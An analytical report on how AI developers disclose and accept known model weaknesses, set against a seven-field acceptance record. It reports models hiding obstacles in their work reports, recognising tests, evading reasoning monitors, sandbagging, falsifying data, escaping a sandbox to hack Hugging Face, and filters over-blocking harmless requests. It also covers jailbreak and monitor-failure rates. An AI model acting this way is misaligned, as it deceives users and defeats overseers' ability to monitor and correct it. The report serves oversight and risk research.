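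OpenAI could let its chief executive continue to accept the remaining risk but have the board appoint the Safety Advisory Group, or at least its chair. It could also require the chief executive to notify the board in writing whenever he goes against the group's advice. Neither change would delay a release that everyone agreed on.

The case for one accountable executive assumes that the executive makes the decision, but OpenAI's framework lets the chief executive delegate it. The framework sets no minimum rank for the delegate and does not exclude people with a direct interest in the launch, so Altman could designate the head of the product that is waiting for the model. OpenAI could add a sentence adopting NASA's rule that a manager who delegates stays accountable.

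## What do system cards say about weaknesses left unfixed?

Developers report unfixed weaknesses in their system cards, usually by comparing the new model with the one before it, and they sometimes describe a safeguard. But in the opening summaries of recent cards, they don't name anyone who accepted a weakness, and they rarely explain why they left it unfixed. The clearest exception is Anthropic's explanation of why it released a model whose filters block too many harmless requests, a weakness that mostly inconveniences customers.

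### Harmful requests that get an answer

Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model rates it "broadly comparable" to its predecessor, Opus 5, in handling harmful requests. However, when testers sent a single harmful request, Opus 5.5 gave a harmless response slightly less often than Opus 5, mainly on illegal substances. In longer conversations, it improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and on influence operations, which are covert attempts to sway public opinion.

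Longer conversations are tested separately because a user can approach a forbidden request in steps. A jealous man might first ask how to find his own lost phone and later ask how to track his ex-wife's phone.

Anthropic also tested Opus 5.5 as an agent that carries out tasks on a computer. The model refused malicious requests less often than any other in the comparison. It also helped most often with legitimate security work and with "dual-use" work, which could serve either an attacker or a defender, so some of its willingness to help is useful to customers. Anthropic ran these tests without the additional safeguards it applies to the released product, so the results probably overstate the risk to the public.

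The overall rating hides that the model behaves better on biological weapons but somewhat worse on surveillance. The improvement may well outweigh the decline, because the worst outcome from biological weapons is so much worse. If Anthropic's managers judged that it did, that would be a respectable reason for releasing the model as it was, but the summary lists the two changes without weighing them against each other.

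Claude Fable 5, an earlier Anthropic model, reportedly regressed in conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic reportedly handled the problem largely through the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. This is a compensating control because it leaves the underlying model unchanged, and it protects people only in conversations that include those instructions. A company that builds its own wellbeing app on the model normally writes its own system prompt and would have to add similar instructions itself. Otherwise, its users could face a much higher risk than users of Anthropic's app, and an acceptance record would need to cover both risks.

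### Jailbreaks and false alarms

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. According to the system card's highlights, as relayed in Mowshowitz's commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), both models resisted jailbreaks less well than before in some tests. OpenAI responded by adjusting what the models refuse when a request is high-risk. Mowshowitz credits the company for reporting this plainly but considers the problem only partly mitigated.

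Anthropic relies heavily on classifiers, the filters that screen a model's conversations for signs of misuse. For Opus 5.5, it chose a "temporarily wider safety margin" against jailbreaks because the model is so capable at cyberattacks. As a simplified example, a classifier might score each conversation from 0 to 100 for signs of an attack and block anything above 80. Lowering the limit to 60 would stop more jailbreaks but also block more students doing computer-security homework. Anthropic acknowledges these false alarms and is working to reduce them.

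Anthropic found no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak in Opus 5.5. The term implies that the company grades jailbreaks by how much harm they could do, so the finding is reassuring about the worst attacks but doesn't rule out less severe ones.

Google has published much vaguer disclosures for some of its models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* model card lists hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact, among the known limitations and describes them as a general limitation of such models. The company says it is continually working to improve jailbreak resistance and has recently strengthened its protections against severe risks. It refers readers to the card for the previous model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, for more about the limitations. A customer cannot tell from this passage whether Gemini 3.7 Flash is easier or harder to jailbreak than Gemini 3.6 Flash.

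### Unreported obstacles and weaker monitoring

GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Suppose a shopkeeper asks GPT-6.2 Astra to update a price list from a supplier's spreadsheet, and the spreadsheet is missing. Astra might fill in last year's prices and report that the list is finished. The shopkeeper could easily have found the spreadsheet if Astra had told her it was missing.

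OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this behaviour in a section called "Blocker Deception". According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce the omissions. As with Fable 5's system prompt, these instructions protect people who use that product. A business that runs Astra in its own software may need to write and test its own instructions.

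Another weakness makes it harder to know how safe Astra is. It showed more signs of recognising that it was in a test than GPT-6 Astra, which Mowshowitz already considered highly aware of tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than it would with a real user. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

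In some tests, Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. Mowshowitz thinks monitors can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape if they have access to both the reasoning and the actions, but he sees no sign that OpenAI has a plan to reverse the trend.

These two findings should lower confidence in the others. If Astra behaves better when it recognises a test, OpenAI's tests may understate how often it hides obstacles from real users. Anyone deciding whether to accept that risk would therefore also need to read about evaluation awareness, which OpenAI lists as a separate highlight.

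### Nine weaknesses against seven fields

The table compares nine of these disclosures with the seven fields of an acceptance record. It covers the passages where developers introduce each weakness, mostly in the summaries at the front of their cards, plus OpenAI's description of the Codex instructions. "Partly" means the developer gives relevant but incomplete information, such as a direction of change without a rate.

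| Weakness at release | Weakness described | Evidence | Remaining risk | Measures in place | Named accepter | Reason for leaving it | Conditions and expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5: more harmful answers, mainly on illegal substances | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | No | No |
| Opus 5.5: worse in long conversations on surveillance and influence operations | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | No | No |
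| Opus 5.5: refuses the fewest malicious requests as an agent | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Opus 5.5: filters block harmless requests | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| GPT-6.2 models: leave out obstacles | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| GPT-6.2 models: resist jailbreaks less well | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| GPT-6.2 Astra: recognises tests more often | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | No | No |
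| GPT-6.2 Astra: evades some monitors better | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | No | No |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash: hallucinations and jailbreaks | Partly | No | No | Partly | No | No | No |

The sample is small and includes only weaknesses that developers chose to put near the front of their cards. Full cards are much longer, and their detailed chapters may contain the missing rates, measures or reasons, so a "No" applies only to the passage, not to the whole card. The table also leaves out Claude Fable 5 and 5.2 and both Gemini 4 models: Argon, from October, and Carbon, which Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced on 10 November in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*. Google may well describe Gemini 4's weaknesses more fully than it described those of a smaller, earlier model.

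A company may still have an internal record of information missing from its public system card. OpenAI's policy requires such a record for catastrophic risks, in the Safeguards Report, but not for ordinary failures such as Astra's unreported obstacles.

Within those limits, developers describe the weakness in eight of the nine cases and partly describe it in the ninth. They give some evidence in seven cases. They describe a measure aimed at the weakness in two cases and a more general measure in two others. They give a reason and a partial condition in one case, and they don't state the remaining risk or name who accepts it in any of the nine.

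### A direction of change is not a rate

The summaries give only partial evidence because they describe most changes in words such as "slightly lower" or "more likely", which can mislead in either direction. If a model's rate of harmless responses falls from 99% to 98.5%, the drop is slight, but harmful responses have risen by half, from 10 to 15 in every 1,000 requests.

A large relative change can also be unimportant. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, cites a headline from The New Stack, a technology news site, that OpenAI's own tests found Astra twice as likely to hide coding failures. Owen points out that the headline does not name the comparison model. Without a starting rate, the doubling could be from one task in 1,000 to two in 1,000, which many customers would tolerate, or from one in five to two in five, which would make Astra's reports close to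 useless.

The remaining risk depends on how severe the harm is and how well the other safeguards work, so even a precise rate would not be enough to judge it. Developers publish one rough guide to severity, the capability threshold. OpenAI determined that both GPT-6.2 models had reached "Critical", its highest level, for cybersecurity, and "High" for biological and chemical dangers. Astra was also the first model it had released to the public at "High" for AI self-improvement. These ratings show how much harm a model could do if its safeguards failed, but not how likely the safeguards are to fail.

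OpenAI answers that it has applied its "strongest safeguards yet". This compares the safeguards with OpenAI's earlier ones. Comparing them with the danger would be more useful, because stronger safeguards may still be inadequate if the danger has grown more than they have improved. Mowshowitz makes a similar criticism of the steps OpenAI took on self-improvement. He calls them "not nothing" but does not expect them to be enough when it matters most.

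### Comparisons with the previous model can hide old problems

Comparing each model with its predecessor helps customers decide whether to upgrade, but is less helpful for tracking a persistent weakness. If the next Opus model handles surveillance requests just as Opus 5.5 does, Anthropic can accurately call the two comparable, and a new reader may not realise that the results used to be better.

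Small regressions can also add up. If a model gives 10 harmful answers per 1,000 requests and each of the next three models gives 10% more than the one before, the rates will be 11, 12.1 and 13.3 per 1,000. The developer could fairly report a slight regression in each system card, but the last model would give a third more harmful answers than the original. Managers at NASA made a similar mistake when they judged each new case of O-ring damage against the damage they had already accepted.

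Mowshowitz argues that even an unchanged score means developers are falling behind if models are getting better at recognising tests and people are giving them more demanding work. This is plausible but hard to confirm, because nobody knows how much of a given score comes from the model recognising the test.

Anthropic's assessment of misalignment risk shows how the baseline for comparison can change. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm as low, up from very low. Three weeks later, the Opus 5.5 summary reported that the assessment "remains" low. Both statements are accurate, but a reader of only the later one would miss the increase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes the alignment risk update in November's Fable 5.2 card as a "delta", meaning a change from an earlier assessment.

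This format saves work and spares regular readers repetition. Developers could keep it and add a column of results to their tables from the same reference model each time, perhaps the first in each family. They could also keep listing each unfixed weakness by name until they fix it, as the US Department of Commerce does in its plans of action.

The cards can also change after publication. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and issued a revised version with a change log two days later. Most of the entries are small corrections to figures, labels and spelling, but one concerns the description of the safeguards on developing frontier language models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card also has a change log. These logs would be a natural place to record that a known jailbreak has become easier to use and that someone has accepted the higher risk.

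### Approving a release and accepting a weakness

Some developers identify who approves a release. In its 2026 update on AI responsibility, Google says Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum "approves model releases". The company's 2025 safety framework was less specific, requiring approval from an "appropriate" governance body. Outsiders can tell from the update which group to ask about Gemini 4, but not who sits on it or which weaknesses its members discussed.

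A determined reader can work out who at Anthropic is answerable for one of the risks. The Opus 5.5 summary bases its view of misalignment on the August 2026 Risk Report, which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had to approve. Those two are therefore answerable for the judgment that the risk of a misalignment catastrophe is low. Readers can't identify anyone in the same way for the illegal-substances results, because the Responsible Scaling Policy is about catastrophes.

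In the GPT-6.2 card, OpenAI writes that "we determined" which capability thresholds the models had reached. Its policy gives the final decision on catastrophic risks to the chief executive or a delegate, so readers can infer that the chief executive was probably responsible for the release, but not whether he delegated the decision.

A general approval might be enough if the approvers had first considered each weakness in the card, as medical device makers must before judging the overall risk. The published approvals for AI models don't show whether anyone did this. The Launch Review forum, for example, may have discussed jailbreaks at length or seen only a brief mention of them.

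Developers could make this clearer by naming, in each chapter of a card, the job whose holder accepted the lesser regressions in it.

### Reasons for releasing a model and reasons for leaving a flaw

In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic cites, as reasons for releasing the model, the best scores so far on its automated behaviour audit, testing by outside evaluators, and a lower tendency to take actions that are hard to reverse. It concedes that its alignment testing "still has limits". OpenAI promotes GPT-6.2 mainly for its performance, citing better results on demanding tasks with less computing.

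These are good reasons to want the models, but they would be equally good if the flaws had been fixed. To justify leaving Astra's omissions in place, OpenAI would have to explain why it didn't fix them first, which it could do in a sentence. Retraining might have taken months or made something else worse, or the instructions in Codex might have made the omissions rare enough. Any of these reasons might persuade a reasonable customer.

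Anthropic gives fuller explanations when the danger is severe. It sells the same underlying model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company can offer Fable to everyone because it has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos through a verification programme. This explanation contains most of an acceptance record, since it gives a danger, a measure to address it, a reason for release and a condition on access. But it concerns the model's general capabilities, and the reason would not cover a particular jailbreak that gets past Fable's safeguards.

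The best reason for leaving a particular flaw unfixed concerns false alarms, where safeguards block harmless requests. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said it had tuned the safeguards conservatively to release the model safely and quickly, with the older Claude Opus 4.8 as a fallback. It again accepted some false alarms with Opus 5.5, this time because of the model's skill at cyberattacks, and described the arrangement as temporary.

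This flaw is easier to admit than the others because excessive caution is hardly embarrassing. The wider margin is temporary, but it also provides extra protection. When Anthropic narrows it again, customers will see fewer refusals, but some jailbreaks that the filters now catch might get through unless the classifiers have improved enough to compensate. Without that improvement, narrowing the margin would mean accepting a higher risk, and the Opus 5.5 summary does not specify when that decision will be made or who will make it.

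## How did OpenAI justify releasing GPT-6 Astra with known weaknesses?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, knowing that it was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company justified the release by saying that Astra broke rules less often than Sol in OpenAI's tests. Developers rarely give a reason for releasing a model with a particular weakness. OpenAI also promised not to let monitoring deteriorate beyond a limit, but it did not publish the limit or name the person who accepted the weakness.

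### From warning to release

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Astra was not involved in the attack, but OpenAI tightened its security before continuing work on Astra. OpenAI describes this sequence across four 2026 documents: *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, *Path to Astra* and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card*.

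| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability in Astra; paused Astra work that fell short of new security rules |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run that it had paused |
| 1 September | Confirmed the Critical rating and judged the safeguards good enough for release |
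| 3 September | Released Astra and its system card |
| 9 September | Revised the card's account of its alignment tests |

In the revision of 9 September, OpenAI added that a test without failures does not show that a model is reliable elsewhere. It also clarified which tests it had built after Astra's training, and rewrote a section on how often Astra reasons about being graded or monitored. The card's summary now includes a sentence on evaluation awareness that is missing from OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day. OpenAI's staff presumably knew these limitations already, so the changes mattered most to outsiders, who for six days had a less cautious account of the main evidence for releasing the model.

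### What a Critical rating required

A model reaches Critical for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used web browser without hints. After 29 hours it had a working attack, but on a version that lacked some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In tests by Irregular, an outside security company, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol, but Irregular observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI cautiously applied the higher rating anyway.

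OpenAI has also promised to halt development after a Critical rating until it has worked out what safeguards the work needs. In August it paused only the Astra work that did not yet meet its new controls. This is consistent with the promise if those controls were the safeguards the work needed, which OpenAI implies but does not state.

OpenAI identified two dangers that the safeguards had to cover. Criminals might use Astra to attack important systems, or Astra might attack something on its own initiative, as the models in the Hugging Face incident had done. For the second danger, OpenAI required a very high standard of alignment, backed by safeguards that could quickly detect and contain unauthorised actions. The weakness in Astra's monitoring therefore affected one of the protections that OpenAI considered necessary for a model this capable.

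### A model that reveals less of its reasoning

Monitorability is how well a monitor, usually another AI model, can tell when a model is misbehaving. OpenAI reports a "substantial decrease" in what monitors can learn from Astra's chain of thought. Astra tends to write shorter and less informative reasoning than Sol, has more control over what it writes, and can do harder tasks without writing any reasoning.

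OpenAI tested how well models can control their reasoning by asking them to follow an arbitrary rule as they reasoned, such as using only lowercase letters. In reasoning of similar length, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measured what models can do without written reasoning. It estimated that Astra could solve about half of the competition maths problems that take a person 31 minutes, compared with under four minutes for Sol. The institute cautioned that Astra's estimate may be too high because the model may have seen some of the problems in training.

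Monitors do much better when they have access to a model's actions as well as its reasoning. In OpenAI's sabotage tests, a specialised monitor with access to both missed almost nothing. The monitoring system OpenAI uses in practice was less dependable, and it sometimes failed to give sabotage the top priority that alerts the security team.

Watching actions is also little help against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, because a deliberate failure can look like an unintended one. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to do this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". The AI publication Transformer left out "reliably" when it quoted this sentence, which made the finding sound more absolute than it was.

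### Why OpenAI went ahead

OpenAI wrote that its alignment results "make us confident in still deploying this model to the wider public". In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 serious cases of misbehaviour by Astra and 73 by Sol. In another test, when the models met a warning or a barrier during office work, Astra tried to get round it 19% of the time and Sol 64%.

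The company gave two further reasons. The worst monitoring results came largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade the monitor. It also found no sign that Astra could hide long reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so a plan too complicated to carry out without written reasoning should still be visible. These reasons are only partly reassuring, because monitorability also fell in ordinary tests, and OpenAI saw some cases in which Astra tried to evade a monitor just because it knew the monitor was there.

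A more awkward problem with OpenAI's main reason is that its testing may have undercounted Astra's misbehaviour. In the coding simulation, OpenAI's monitor identified misbehaviour by judging the model's chain of thought. If Astra's reasoning reveals less than Sol's, the monitor could have missed some cases, which would account for part of the drop from 73 to 34. This should affect the result on warnings less, because going round a barrier is visible in a model's actions.

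Astra might also have behaved well because it recognised the tests. Apollo Research found that Astra mentioned being tested in 41% of samples, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment. When OpenAI left out the tasks in its coding simulation in which either model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This helps OpenAI's case, although a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

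The UK institute simulated a difficult hacking exercise in which internet access appeared to be available by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, but in only two of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. This fits OpenAI's claim that Astra usually respects explicit restrictions, but Astra was much less dependable without them. It often suspected that the exercise was a simulation, and nobody knows how much that affected its behaviour.

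A comparison with Sol also leaves out how much more damage Astra could do. If Astra misbehaved half as often but each incident were three times as harmful, its total risk would be 50% higher than Sol's. OpenAI added safeguards for this reason, but it did not estimate whether they were enough to offset the greater potential damage.

OpenAI also did not explain why it released Astra before improving the monitoring, although it had just shown that it was willing to delay training. The company may have had no quick fix, since it was still investigating why Astra had gained so much control over its reasoning and whether the change could be reversed in future models.

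### Compensating controls and their gaps

To compensate for Astra's known weaknesses, OpenAI relies mainly on a monitoring system that reads the model's reasoning and actions while customers use it. The system can pause or end a conversation if it detects a serious problem. OpenAI uses a similar system internally, and staff who receive a top-priority alert are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimated that internal monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers.

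The monitor runs alongside Astra's work instead of approving each step, so Astra can do harm before the monitor intervenes. OpenAI acknowledges this and says the monitor may also miss misbehaviour altogether. Coverage depends on how a customer connects to the model. One interface has no monitoring because it does not let Astra reason and use tools at the same time. For some requests through another interface, the monitor can raise an alert but cannot automatically pause the conversation.

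Customers who want to monitor Astra themselves may have less information. They see summaries of its reasoning, and in the UK institute's tests, up to 80% of the summaries were missing from long simulated cyberattacks.

Other safeguards mainly target people who would misuse the model. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, up from 59% for Sol, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. It initially restricted advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for vetted defenders. These measures offer much less protection against a model that acts without anyone's instructions, and the weaker monitoring matters most in that case.

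### A limit without a figure

OpenAI told reporters at the launch that the decline in monitorability was serious, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In the card, OpenAI wrote that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations.

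Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made a somewhat different promise at the launch event. According to Transformer, he said the company "will withhold scaling until we can regain enough confidence". Scaling means training more powerful models, so his promise could take effect well before a release. He did not mention the exception.

Neither statement included a figure, a test or the name of whoever would decide that OpenAI had reached the limit. The company promised to share more about its approach "in the coming months", but the card still had no figure on 20 October. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was even better at evading some monitors. Readers of the September card could not tell whether this brought the company closer to its limit or past it. NASA chose its limit on O-ring damage badly, but because the limit was a number, investigators could see when a flight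 had exceeded it.

Setting a threshold for monitorability would be difficult because it varies with the task, the length of the reasoning and what the monitor can see. But in January the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommended developing standards to measure it and making it a key metric in deployment decisions. OpenAI measured monitorability thoroughly but published no threshold, so almost any result could be compatible with release.

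### Objections from inside and outside OpenAI

Two OpenAI researchers objected publicly, in posts that Transformer quoted. Tomek Korbak, first author of a 2025 paper on monitorability, was "deeply worried" by the decline in monitorability. He called it a core part of the company's safety strategy with "no good substitute now". OpenAI's card presents monitoring as an extra layer behind alignment. The two views are compatible, but if Korbak is right, OpenAI has little to fall back on when alignment fails.

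Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring, was "very worried" that Astra was deliberately doing badly on safety tasks it disliked. The available tests do not suggest a high rate of this. The UK institute found no sabotage of safety research in its unprompted test. In a simulated research task run by Apollo, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But OpenAI doubts it could reliably catch covert sandbagging, so it cannot easily rule out the behavior Williams worried about.

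Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, was not encouraged when particular kinds of misbehaviour fell to almost zero, because he suspected OpenAI of suppressing specific problems without fixing the underlying cause. OpenAI partly addresses this concern in the revised card. It says it built several of the tests after Astra's training had finished, and did not train Astra on copies of the test based on the incident. It did penalise cheating in other tasks, and it argues that what Astra learned from this carried over to an unfamiliar situation.

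Astra's design also drew criticism. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) describes a method called recurrent depth, in which a model passes its intermediate results through the same layers several times before writing anything, so part of its reasoning never appears as text. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if reports of this were true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the approach "potentially reckless" and pointed out that investigators had relied on chains of thought to reconstruct the Hugging Face attack.

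Pachocki replied that OpenAI had worked to preserve monitoring since its first reasoning models, and that monitoring might get harder for reasons unrelated to design. He and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of the method to keep Astra's reasoning readable. OpenAI says in the card that it is "quite confident" that design changes did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. It does not say the same about Astra's ability to work without written reasoning, so the critics' question is only partly answered.

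Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, was more concerned about competitors. He told Pachocki that they might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard. TNW (2026) noted that people on both sides of the argument had written about the problem together 14 months earlier.

*GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had gone through the standard testing with the US government, which asked for no changes. He did not say whether the tests covered the weaker monitoring, so this does not amount to official approval of it.

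### Who accepted the weakness?

The public record contains something for each of the seven fields of an acceptance record:

| Field | What OpenAI has published | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness | Astra's reasoning reveals less, and Astra has more control over it | The cause |
| Evidence | Its own tests, plus limited testing by outsiders | How Astra behaves when it does not suspect a test |
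| Remaining risk | Evasion is probably limited to tasks that need no written reasoning | How likely serious harm is |
| Measures in place | Alignment training; monitoring of reasoning and actions | How often the monitor misses real misbehaviour |
| Named accepter | "OpenAI leadership" | The person, and whether they considered this weakness separately |
| Reason | Astra respects restrictions more often than Sol | Why OpenAI did not wait |
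| Conditions and expiry | No further decline beyond a limit | The limit, the date of any review, and who decides |

The entry for who accepted the risk comes from the system card's section on catastrophic risks, where OpenAI writes that its leadership determined that the safeguards were sufficient for launch, after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. "Leadership" probably means Sam Altman or his delegate, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. In the chapter on monitoring, OpenAI attributes the decision to release Astra despite its weakness only to "us".

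OpenAI was more specific about a smaller risk in a chapter it added on 29 September about dots, always-on agents that use Astra to handle email and other tasks. Testers posing as colleagues or online services had tried to trick the agents into revealing private information. OpenAI changed the agents' rules in response, but some known vulnerabilities remained. It considered release appropriate because attacks typically required a lot of preparation and either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques, and they were often hard to reproduce.

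This reason is about the flaw itself, whereas the reason for accepting Astra's weaker monitoring is mostly about the model's generally good behaviour. The reason about the flaw is also easier to check, because one simple, repeatable attack would disprove it. OpenAI promised to keep testing after release, but did not say whether such an attack would lead it to withdraw the agents or who would decide.

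## Can an AI model's failures be measured well enough to accept?

OpenAI released its dots agents with known vulnerabilities partly because attacks on them were often hard to reproduce. "Hard to reproduce" could mean that an attack works once in 20 attempts or once in 20,000, and whoever accepts the risk would need to know which. They would also need to know how many people will try the attack, how much harm each success does, and how often other safeguards prevent that harm. Tests can show fairly well how often an attack works under particular conditions, but developers often have to guess the other figures.

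### Scam letters: a worked example

Suppose a model should refuse to write letters in which a fraudster poses as the recipient's bank, and it refuses all 1,000 independent requests that testers send. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If it failed 0.3% of the time, it would have about a 5% chance (0.997^1000) of refusing all 1,000, so statisticians treat 0.3% as the upper limit at 95% confidence. A shortcut for finding this limit is to divide three by the number of tests. Drug companies use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in their trials.

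If people send the model 10 million such requests a year, a failure rate of 0.3% would mean 30,000 scam letters. This is an upper limit, so the true number could be 300 or none.

How much a clean result is worth depends on how rare the failure is. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated this for a test of 520 prompts, the size of one widely used set of harmful requests:

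| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 520 tests | Tests needed to cut that chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 299,572 |

A test that finds no failures is therefore strong evidence that a model has no common failures, but almost no evidence that it has no rare ones. Kaur uses the point about common failures to answer critics who dismiss safety tests altogether.

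Suppose the testers find a jailbreak that produces a usable letter 0.2% of the time. A fraudster can cheaply run it 500 times, and if the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.998^500, or about 63%. After 2,300 attempts it is 99%. One letter may be enough, because the fraudster can send it to 50,000 pensioners, so the chance of at least one success matters more here than the average rate.

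The same arithmetic applies to agents that work unattended. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) gives the example of an agent that fails in at most 0.5% of its actions. At that rate, the agent has a 99.3% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 actions.

The company also has two filters that check the model's letters, and each misses 1% of the scams. If their errors are independent, both filters miss ten of every 100,000 scam letters. If they always miss the same letters, 1,000 get through. Developers rarely know where the actual number falls between these two figures.

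### Do safeguards fail independently?

Adding safeguards can greatly reduce risk if they fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) illustrates this with ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time, which would all fail together only once in ten billion times. But a small shared weakness can undo most of this benefit, as *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) explains for the protection systems at the LHC, the particle collider near Geneva. Suppose neither of the company's filters can detect scams written in Welsh, and one scam letter in 1,000 is in Welsh. About 110 scam letters in 100,000 would then get through, 11 times as many as if the filters failed independently.

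Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often two safeguards miss the same harmful action. The test used 560 harmful actions that an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a database. Two AI judges each missed 10.5% of them. Both judges missed 5.2% of the actions, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. When Yang paired one of the judges with a list of fixed rules, both missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from independent errors. A developer would therefore do better to combine different kinds of safeguard than to add a second AI judge. However, the actions came from fixed collections, and nobody was trying to get past both safeguards at once.

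Test results can also overlap, because testers often write one request and rephrase it many times. A model that refuses the first version will probably refuse the others. If the company's 1,000 requests were 40 basic ones with 25 versions each, and results within each group were only slightly correlated (0.1), Kaur's formula counts them as about 294 independent tests. The upper limit rises to about 1%, or 100,000 letters a year.

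Developers could report enough for readers to correct for this, but few do. Kaur cites the card for Claude 2, a 2023 model, in which Anthropic reported harmful answers to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. The rate per answer is the one that matters for release, because users receive individual answers.

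### Failures too rare to appear in a test

When a test finds no failures, a developer can learn more by measuring how close the model came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each test request, including requests the model would nearly always refuse. They then fitted a line to the ten highest results and extended it to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

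This is impressive for such a small sample, but a factor of ten could decide whether a risk is acceptable. The method also assumes that the test includes the kinds of request that cause the worst failures. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tried the method on eleven models, using real user messages marked as toxic to forecast how likely each model was to begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven. The paper suggests training models so that their worst failures are easier to forecast, which greatly reduced the error in two artificial settings. Whoever accepts the risk might reasonably prefer a slightly worse model whose failures are predictable.

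### Attackers who adapt

The 0.2% success rate came from a fixed jailbreak, but a safeguard has no single failure rate against people who adapt their attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven safeguards against two kinds of automated attacker. The only safeguard that stopped nearly all of the first attacker's attempts let through several times as many from the second, even though the second had a much smaller budget. They also found that estimates from separate tests of each safeguard made the combination look safer than it was.

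Skilled human testers help, but the person accepting the risk can easily overcount their trials. Kaur counts 100 messages from one tester, each adapted to the last reply, as a single trial. One trial can still be valuable if the testers rarely break safe models. If a team breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failed attempt to break a model divides the odds that it is unsafe by nine. If the team also breaks 85% of safe models, a failed attempt reduces those odds by only a third.

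Whoever accepts the risk should therefore ask whether the same testing team could break a model with a known weakness. According to Kaur, developers routinely have such models but almost never report how well their testers did against them.

### Models that notice tests

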